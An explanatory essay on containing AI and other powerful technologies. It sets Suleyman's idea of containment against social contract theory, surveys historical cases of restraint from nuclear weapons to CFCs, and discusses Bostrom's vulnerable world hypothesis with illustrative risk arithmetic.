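# Containing powerful technologies, and what AI developers, states and citizens owe one another

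## What do containment and the social contract mean when the subject is AI?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), containment means keeping a powerful technology under society's control as it spreads. This use of the word comes largely from Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book about AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms), Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar offered containment as the unifying idea that they thought the discussion of technological risk lacked.

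Someone has to exercise this kind of control. A government that can shut down an AI system has power over people who may never have agreed to that power, and so does a company that decides who may use one. Philosophers have long addressed this problem through the social contract, the idea that political power needs terms that the people subject to it have accepted or could reasonably accept.

### Containment

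Suleyman defines containment both as an ability and as a set of means. *FROM THE PAGE* (Suleyman, 2025), an excerpt from his book reissued by the publisher, describes the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. The essay *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) describes the means as "interlinked and mutually reinforcing technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" for maintaining societal control. The ability is the standard a society has to meet, which in the extreme case means being able to refuse a technology altogether, and the mechanisms are how it would meet that standard. They range from safety measures inside a model to audits, licences, treaties, the habits of engineers and public protest; his full programme has ten layers.

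He takes such a broad view of containment because he thinks regulation is necessary but will fall short. Regulators write rules for what they can anticipate. Those rules do not stop determined criminals or prevent accidents, and they leave commercial and military incentives in place. Containment also has to address both the spread of a technology and what people do with it. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Inventions can also have results their makers did not intend. Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, and the makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer.

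AI researchers sometimes use "containment" in a narrower sense, to mean confining a system to an isolated computer so that it cannot act on the outside world. Suleyman reserves confinement for extreme cases such as rogue malware or an engineered pathogen. Perfectly confining a system in one laboratory would give a society no control over the same system in another, so confinement can be at most one of the technical mechanisms of containment in the broader sense.

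The other use comes from the Cold War. In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent a telegram urging Washington to resist the expansion of Soviet influence, and containment in that sense shaped American foreign policy for the next forty years, as Shapiro (2023) recounts in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*. Suleyman's version is similarly broad and long-term, but it isn't directed at an enemy. He wants a balance of power between humans and their tools. In practice the two uses can overlap. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he suggested that the thinking behind American export controls on technology for China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. A restriction on chips can hold back a rival, a technology or both, and its sponsors may not say which they intend.

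### Why AI is hard to contain, and the terms this requires

*AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023) lists questions for judging how containable a technology is. By most of these measures, AI is hard to contain. Unlike a single-purpose nuclear weapon, AI has many uses. It is more information than matter, its price is falling, it can act without supervision, and a country that gives it up loses a large economic and military advantage. Physical constraints do favour containment, because making advanced chips requires rare machines and skills found in few places.

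Those chips supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. According to Suleyman, the compute behind large models grew a billionfold over the decade to January 2024. Only a few companies can pay for training on the largest scale. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

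Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published those numbers, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot then recall the copies. Suleyman told Axios that humans would keep control even then, because AI depends on chips and cables and the internet is fairly well policed. That conclusion seems hasty, because policing the internet may slow the distribution of a model but does little about a copy already on a private machine.

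An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running software or placing orders, without a person directing each step. Bhaskar and Suleyman proposed testing for a strong version by asking whether an AI could make a million dollars on the internet by itself. Agents matter here because they give people with access to a model the capacity to get things done. Bhaskar and Suleyman therefore see power itself spreading to people who could never have built a factory or an aircraft carrier.

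### The social contract and legitimacy

All versions of the social contract hold that the agreement of everyone subject to collectively enforced arrangements shows that those arrangements have some moral standing, such as being legitimate, just or binding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* roughly puts it. The versions differ over who agrees with whom and what they exchange.

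Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the premise that people are roughly equal in the danger they pose to one another. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or in alliance with others, so without a common power everybody has reason to strike first. People escape this by agreeing with one another to hand the right of governing themselves to a sovereign, whom they obey in return for security. The sovereign is not a party to the agreement and so cannot break it, which leaves subjects with very few grounds for complaint. But their duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

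Locke argues in *The Second Treatise on Government* (1690) that such a bargain would be foolish. In his account, people give up the power to judge and punish wrongs themselves in return for a known law, an impartial judge and enough force to carry out the judgment. Government holds its power in trust for those ends. If rulers betray the trust, the power returns to the people, who judge for themselves whether a betrayal has happened. Locke also makes a point that bears directly on AI, that a person exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 is worse off than a person exposed to the arbitrary will of 100,000 separate individuals.

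Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), wanted more than protection and a right of dismissal. He wanted an association that defends each member with the force of all, and in which each "may still obey himself alone". Citizens obey laws they make together and get security without a master. John Rawls, the American philosopher who revived the tradition in the twentieth century, made the agreement hypothetical. In his thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, free and equal people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own characteristics or their idea of a good life. They give up the chance to bargain from strength. In return, according to Rawls in *Justice as Fairness*, they get cooperation on terms they would agree to if their relations with one another were fair.

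Legitimacy is the rightfulness of holding and using power over others, which is distinct from whether the power is legal or does good. Social scientists often use the word differently. The sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate if its people believed in it, which researchers can measure with a survey. Philosophers ask whether people have good reason to believe in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes Philip Pettit's view that legitimacy is separate from justice, so a state that imposes an excellent social order in the wrong way is still illegitimate. Bernard Williams held that a legitimate state must provide security and also justify how it does so. For Hobbes, a sovereign only has to protect people to be legitimate.

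These distinctions matter for AI because the people who want to contain it and the people who build it both tend to justify their actions by the results. A developer may handle a dangerous model wisely without having had the right to decide how to handle it.

### A third party

Classical social contract theories describe two parties, the ruler and the subject. Companies are subjects who obey the law, and in exchange the state enforces their contracts and protects their property. One could reasonably argue that AI doesn't change this arrangement, because governments can license AI developers as they license aircraft manufacturers. Suleyman points to aviation, where private manufacturers and airlines operate under strict licensing and flying has become remarkably safe.

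This is legally right, but the facts raise a difficulty. A frontier developer can have capabilities, such as finding flaws in computer systems, that affect the security of the state and of every citizen. Nobody elected the developer, and no government commissioned its work as governments commissioned nuclear weapons. Officials who want to know what a new model can do depend heavily on the company that trained it. When that company writes its own safety rules and then decides whether it has kept them, there is no impartial judge in Locke's sense.

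Power is also moving in two directions. Suleyman, quoted in Noema's *Containing AI In Open Societies*, observes that the internet created a few giants and "a million tribes", and he expects something similar of AI. The giants begin to do things that people used to expect of states. The tribes, which are small groups and individuals, gain means of attack that only states used to have, and this revives the danger Hobbes began with. The state loses power to both, though it is the only one of the three with a claim to act for the public.

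So there are three relations to settle, and the first is between developer and state. One question is whether a company owes its own government the use of its systems on the government's terms, which is the question behind the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Another is how far the state should supervise the developer. Mallaby argues in *The AI Trilemma* that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive when they decide this, and that these goals partly conflict.

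Developers owe citizens care, above all a duty not to expose them to grave risks they had no say in. Locke noted that most agreements are mere bargains, which leave the parties' political relationship unchanged. Accepting terms of service is a bargain of this kind, and someone harmed by a model they never used has not agreed even to that. The first binding laws on frontier AI, from 2025 and 2026, make some of the developers' duty a legal requirement.

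The state owes its citizens protection and, on Locke's condition, must not use its power over them arbitrarily. AI puts pressure on both obligations, because it gives attackers new means and governments new ways to watch their own people. It may also change what citizens can offer in return, if the state comes to need their work less. OpenAI, a private company that was never a party to this relationship, has published its own proposal for a new social contract.

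### Suleyman's dilemma

Bhaskar and Suleyman use "containment" to mean a narrow path between catastrophe and mass surveillance. They argue that if AI and synthetic biology spread unchecked, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe, perhaps through an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack or an automated war. They grant that each of these may be unlikely, but think the possible losses are too large to ignore. In their view, a state that sets out to remove the risk needs to know what everybody is doing with the technology, and so becomes a surveillance state that sacrifices freedom and progress.

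Whether such a path exists is a separate question. Suleyman writes that containment does not look possible but must be possible all the same. The need for containment is not evidence that anyone can achieve it. In a passage from the book quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, he accepts that stopping proliferation means "real censorship", possibly well beyond national borders, and admits that he is not always sure where the right balance lies. He also has an interest in the answer, because licensing would limit who may build the most powerful systems and he has led companies that build AI throughout this debate.

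In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman puts his hope in a stronger nation-state. Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025), who reviewed the book for an American military journal, reply that no single state can expect to contain a technology that almost anyone could eventually use, so containment has to be international and states have to give up some sovereignty for it. They may well be right about the scale, but their remedy makes the other half of the dilemma harder, because an authority above the states would be further from the people whose consent Locke required, and harder for them to dismiss.

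How much power people will accept in a sovereign's hands depends on whether they most fear the violence of individuals, as Hobbes did, or a ruler with 100,000 men at his command, as Locke did. AI adds uncertainty about how much power containment would require. Aviation shows that strict control need not bring tyranny, but airliners are few, expensive and hard to hide. Training frontier models is similar, as long as it needs vast amounts of compute. But an open-weight model can run on a private computer, and a state that wanted to control its use would have to look inside that computer. The conflict between containing AI and limiting state power is therefore mild if the dangerous capabilities stay with a handful of large developers, and severe if they spread.

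## Has a powerful technology ever been contained, and what made it possible?

Suleyman bases his case for containment on his reading of history. He thinks every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, then spreads widely. He gives the printing press and the combustion engine as examples. Carl Benz built the first practical car in 1885, and eight years later he had sold 69. A little over a century later, the world had more than two billion combustion engines, in everything from lawnmowers to container ships.

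One problem with this argument is that people tend to call a technology foundational only after it has spread. According to a review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread worldwide. Such a list could hardly include a technology that somebody stopped. It shows that useful inventions often spread, but not how often societies have tried to hold one back and succeeded.

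Suleyman also argues that AI and synthetic biology will be unusually hard to contain, and this argument depends less on the list of historical cases. Bhaskar and Suleyman name four features that make containment hard, all made worse by falling costs. The effects are asymmetric, meaning that a few people with a laptop or a small laboratory could do damage that once took an army. Development is very fast, so rules go out of date quickly. The technologies are "omni-use", useful for almost anything, as electricity is, so restricting one harmful use will tend to obstruct many good ones. They are also increasingly autonomous, so people could lose control of a system even if it has not spread.

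Incentives also work against containment. ReadinGraphics' *Book Summary* lists rivalry between states, profit and open research among the forces Suleyman describes. A state that holds back risks falling behind its rivals, a company that does so risks losing market share, and researchers build their reputations by publishing.

### The trouble with waves

Suleyman compares technologies to waves, which people can ride or go under but not turn back. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, object that professional historians would find the metaphor simplistic. They don't develop the point, but Maas (2022), in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, collected cases that support it, in which law, taste or error held a technology back. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars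 had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then lost it partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine.

Maas, who studies AI governance, also lists weapons and machines that states planned and then abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built get little attention, while failures of arms control are memorable. That seems right, but Maas accepts that some of these projects ended because they looked unworkable or cost too much. Those cases are weak evidence that a state would give up something that worked and was worth the money.

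Deliberate control of a technology's spread in peacetime is also fairly new. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) dates it to the atomic bomb in 1945. Earlier agreements, such as the Hague Conventions of 1899, governed how armies used weapons in war. Much of the history behind Suleyman's law therefore comes from periods when few governments had either the means or the wish to limit a technology's spread.

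### Nuclear weapons

Scientists and officials were suggesting international control of atomic energy as early as 1944, before anyone had built a bomb. The United States made its first formal proposal in 1946, when it was the only country with a bomb. The proposal grew out of a report by a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In it, the committee called for an international authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine, oversee nuclear research and production, and inspect countries for secret programmes. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that the committee wanted to rely on a physical bottleneck, the supply of ore, because it did not expect secrecy to last. A bomb requires material as well as knowledge, and experts at the time believed uranium ore was rare.

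Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations commission on atomic energy, then added sanctions to the plan that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his version, the United States would begin destroying its own bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, proposed that disarmament come before controls, and neither government would give way.

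Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". The two governments wanted different things, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of agreement. A fairer plan might also have failed, but fairness did matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals will not see a proposal as equitable if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

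The bottleneck also moved from uranium ore to the plants that enrich uranium or produce plutonium. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone expected, and nobody could realistically own all the mines, but the plants were still large, expensive and scarce. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would have happened if a bomb had needed only common materials.) The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states founded in 1957, therefore inspects nuclear facilities rather than owning them. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme shared reactor technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. Summerscales notes that France, India and Pakistan received such help and later built weapons anyway.

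The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to work towards disarmament. The IAEA checks compliance but cannot punish anyone. It reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Inspectors can also miss things. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and inspections followed.

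Still, nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than well-informed people feared. President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said that without a test ban the number of nuclear powers might rise from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. He was arguing for a treaty, so the figures were partly a warning. But according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, they drew on a secret study in which his defence secretary expected eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built bombs, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Maas estimates that states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which they abandoned.

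Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Limits on the size of arsenals have held up less well than limits on the number of states that have them. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI expects the long decline in the global number of warheads to reverse.

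In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but they agreed to no limits on nuclear arms. President Trump told Reuters afterwards that limits would be very hard to negotiate (The Straits Times, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, 2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia still carry out a range of Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk.

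Suleyman calls nuclear weapons a "very partial and uneasy exception" to his rule, and he cites a long series of accidents and close calls, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. People can only look back on a history they survived, so they may mistake a run of good luck for good management. Researchers who study extinction risk call this the anthropic shadow. It applies with full force only to disasters that leave nobody to study them, and a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left survivors who could study it. But even without that effect, eighty years without nuclear war is a single run of events that might easily have gone differently, which is a strong reason not to treat it as proof that the controls work. The role of luck is a much weaker objection to the record on proliferation, because luck in avoiding war doesn't explain why Sweden and Australia have no bomb.

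### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members never created an inspectorate. They report on their own activities and consult one another when suspicions arise. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues argue that the programme went undetected because the convention lacked verification. They also note that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly because inspectors might learn companies' secrets.

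The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. The organisation that implements it, based in The Hague, has 193 member states. It inspects industrial sites, can investigate an accusation at short notice, and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. Syria still used chemical weapons, and lost some of its rights under the convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents for enforceable control of AI.

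Verification may not explain the whole difference. An army needs chemical agents in bulk, and their ingredients can be traced through industry. A pathogen can grow from a tiny sample in the equipment that vaccine makers use, so inspectors would have had a harder job under any treaty. The damage was probably limited because generals had little use for a weapon that might infect their own troops, especially if they already had nuclear ones. That would not restrain a terrorist group that wanted indiscriminate harm.

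### Genetic research

Researchers have sometimes been the first to call for restraint. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Laboratories largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that increased with the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded, then relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

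Asilomar was a limited success. The scientists wanted to continue the research safely, not to stop it spreading. They also acted before there was much money in the research. By 1982 an American company was selling insulin made with the technique, and a similar request by then would have had to get past shareholders.

Editing the human germline means making genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit. Dozens of countries already prohibited it when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime. The only other publicly confirmed birth from an edited embryo is a third child from his experiment.

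No inspectors enforce this restraint. The world learned of the twins because He Jiankui wanted credit for them, and a clinic that wanted to keep such births secret could perhaps have done so. Demand is low because most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened, which is safer, and this may matter more than the law. Meanwhile, the editing tools have spread to laboratories everywhere and produced a licensed treatment for sickle-cell disease, so states have contained only one use of the technology.

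### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The most complete success in this record is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production on a schedule. Poorer countries had longer to comply, and rich countries later paid into a fund to help them. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. Suleyman himself counts the phase-out as a precedent, according to the blog survival8's summary of his book (2026).

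States report their own production, but treaty members can also detect cheating by sampling the air, even on another continent. Few if any other treaties seem to allow this kind of check. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements at monitoring stations showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

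Phasing out CFCs was easier than containing AI in one important respect, since people could keep their refrigerators. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to make a further agreement in 2016 to restrict them.

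### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The longest example of containment is Japan's control of guns. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family won control of the country around 1600, its government concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required licences for it, and severely limited foreign contact. Gunmaking stagnated and large-scale warfare stopped. Maas describes the result as a 250-year firearms ban, but "ban" is too strong, because farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals.

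The shogunate had defeated its rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad, so it lost little by letting its weapons fall behind. That changed in 1853, when American warships arrived and forced it to deal with a better-armed power. The P2P Foundation's paraphrase of Suleyman's book lists Tokugawa Japan among attempts at containment that failed in the long run, along with resistance to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle. That standard is very demanding, because a policy that lasts 250 years has achieved a great deal, and one of Suleyman's ten proposals is to create choke points just to buy time.

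### The conditions that recur

Five conditions that make containment easier recur in these cases: the technology needs scarce inputs, outsiders can see people making or using it, few actors are capable of it, acceptable substitutes exist, and private parties gain little from it.

| Case | Scarce inputs | Visible activity | Few capable actors | Substitutes | Limited private gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
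| Nuclear weapons | Yes: enriched uranium, plutonium | Mostly | Yes | Partly: protection by an ally | Yes | Nine nuclear states; limits on arsenals have lapsed |
| Biological weapons | No | No | At first | Yes: other weapons | Yes | Ban without inspection; secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Partly | No | Yes: other weapons | Yes | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria broke the ban |
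| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes: safer experiments | At first | Short pause, then safety rules |
| Germline editing | No | Partly | No | Yes: embryo screening | So far | One known breach, in 2018 |
| CFCs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: makers sold the substitutes | Almost complete phase-out |
| Firearms in Japan | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes: older weapons | Yes, in peacetime | Controls lasted until an outside threat |
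| Training frontier AI | Yes: advanced chips | Partly | Yes | Few | No | Undecided |
| Copying finished AI models | No | No | No | Partly: access through the developer | No | Published models already spread freely |

Seven historical cases are too few to rank the conditions, and anyone who looks for conditions after seeing the outcomes will find some that fit. But the cases do suggest two ways to succeed. Governments restricted nuclear weapons mainly through supply, because the materials were hard to make and the plants hard to hide. With CFCs and germline editing, demand was weak or could be met by alternatives. Japan had both advantages until 1853. Neither advantage is guaranteed to last. For countries such as Germany, American protection has been a substitute for a bomb of their own, and SIPRI reports that several European governments now want similar arrangements with France and Britain.

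### How AI compares

Training a frontier model, like building a nuclear weapon, requires scarce and costly inputs, in this case chips. Data centres are also large and use a great deal of electricity. But outsiders cannot see what the chips are computing, since a training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data centre. To find out, someone would have to inspect the site or build reporting into the hardware. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that nuclear developments are easier than AI developments for one state to verify without another's help.

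The scarcity of chips may not last either. In 1946 Oppenheimer's committee based its plan on uranium being rare, but within about a decade the ore was found to be plentiful. Chips are much harder to make than ore is to mine, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and states cut off from foreign chips have a strong reason to make their own.

Demand makes even the training of frontier models hard to contain. The US government held a monopoly on atomic energy after 1946, so no company stood to lose a market if diplomats agreed to controls. Private companies lead the development of AI and sell it throughout the economy. Maas observes that states found it easier to drop projects that were far from completion and would yield no profit until then, but AI developers can sell a product at almost every stage. Governments also have strong reasons to continue.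 Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which further advances in AI stop adding value.

AI also has no equivalent of Hiroshima or the ozone hole, harms so plain that governments with little else in common could agree on what to prevent. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that attempts to govern future technologies may have to begin before any such harm occurs.

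Copying of finished models is much harder to contain, because it meets none of the supply conditions. The best substitute for a copy is access through the developer's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. Many users will accept that, but the ones a government most wants to stop have good reason not to. Copies are also permanent, whereas the ozone layer could start to recover once factories stopped making CFCs. This difference helps explain why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* focuses on the supply of computing power, which governments can restrict before there is a model to publish or steal.

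## Does the risk of catastrophe justify far stronger policing and global government?

Governments were able to slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly because bomb material is scarce, and that scarcity was luck. When physicists first thought about nuclear chain reactions in the 1930s, they did not know how hard a bomb would be to build, and it might have turned out to be easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would happen to a civilisation with worse luck. The paper's claim is conditional, though critics often read it as a plea for world government and total surveillance.

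### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one can put a ball back once it is drawn. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, because its technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

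His main example is a world in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933. If he asks colleagues to stop publishing but won't explain why, few will listen, and if he explains, he spreads the secret. The US government could close physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason. Scientists abroad would discover it themselves. Even after a ban on glass, pieces would remain scattered about for years. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, he expects that people would destroy many cities, and that the survivors would live with paid informants, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials.

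Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that will make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything as bad. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom deliberately set the bar below extinction because he wanted a harm just bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

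The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for three features of the present world:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
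- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### How a technology could devastate civilisation

The easy bomb is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. The more damage each attack does, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a pathogen that kills billions in the same time, one success anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both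 sought nuclear and biological weapons, so groups that might try do exist.

In other cases the danger comes from the incentives of powerful actors (Type-2a). During the Cold War, both superpowers had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so neither had much to gain by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack before the other did. Nick Bostrom calls this "safe first strike". A race to build superintelligent AI could create similar incentives, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a less cautious rival.

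Devastation could also build up from many small acts that people have ordinary reasons to commit (Type-2b). Global warming builds up this way, and Bostrom imagines a worse version in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees.

Finally, a catastrophe could happen by accident (Type-0). His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a yield of about six megatons from the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15, because they had assumed one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Better policing would do little to prevent such a mistake, since the people making it would believe they were acting responsibly.

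### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Four things could, in principle, make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, or effective global governance. Bostrom thinks a complete halt to technology is unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, scientists could decline to work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks instead. But if the destructive technology keeps its advantage over any defence, this only delays the danger.

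Changing motives could help when a handful of states hold the dangerous capability, because rivals that became as friendly as Finland and Sweden would have little reason to strike first. It helps much less when the capability is widespread, because if one person can destroy civilisation, the number of people who want to must fall to zero.

Narrower measures have limits too. Censorship doesn't prevent rediscovery, controls on materials fail if the materials are widely available, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom therefore concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance would enable civilisation to cope with black balls in general.

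To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI systems. If the software detects suspicious activity, a human officer looks at the recording and can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost $140 a person each year and could cover the whole world for less than one per cent of global GDP. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways people might use such a system.

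Policing within states would not stop states from attacking one another, and Bostrom notes that it might make wars worse by giving governments more control over their people. He therefore adds global governance. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

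### The arithmetic of misuse

The case for watching individuals depends on how many people could cause a disaster and how likely each of them is to do it. Suppose N people have the capability and each uses it in a given year with probability p. If they act independently, the chance that none of them uses it that year is (1−p)^N, so the yearly risk of at least one disaster is 1−(1−p)^N.

Nobody knows the true value of p. The figures below are purely illustrative and set it at one in ten million.

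| People with the capability | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | Near certainty |

Limiting access from a million people to ten thousand reduces the yearly risk almost a hundredfold. Ten thousand people would take a century to create the risk that a million create in one year. Smaller restrictions may achieve almost nothing if a capability has already spread widely. Cutting access from 100 million people to 50 million, for instance, leaves the yearly risk above 99 per cent.

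This is the basic argument for keeping a dangerous AI capability on a developer's servers instead of publishing the model. It applies only if the model supplies what people lack. Someone who gets weapon instructions from an AI system may still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and N includes only people who have everything they need.

According to the formula, halving p reduces the risk as much as halving N, and when the risk is small, halving either one roughly halves it. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. His figure is lower because he treats the size of the danger as uncertain. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation is uncertain across several factors of ten. On a logarithmic scale, halving a number moves it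 by only about three-tenths of a factor of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over four factors of ten, halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, which fits his estimate.

The assumption of independence also ignores the possibility that one attack may inspire others. If publicity raised p tenfold among a million capable people, the yearly risk would rise from 9.5 to 63 per cent. A shared ideology or a war could move many people at once, which makes both several attacks in the same year and long quiet periods more likely. The value of p may also depend on how people get access. A laboratory that screens its staff can keep out some dangerous people, whereas open access admits those who went looking for a weapon. Because a few people probably account for most of the total risk, good screening could reduce it far more than simply giving fewer people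 access.

Years without a disaster are also evidence, but weak evidence. With a million capable people and p at one in ten million, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of ten years without a disaster. A decade without one should lower one's estimate of p somewhat, but it would be rash to conclude that there was no danger.

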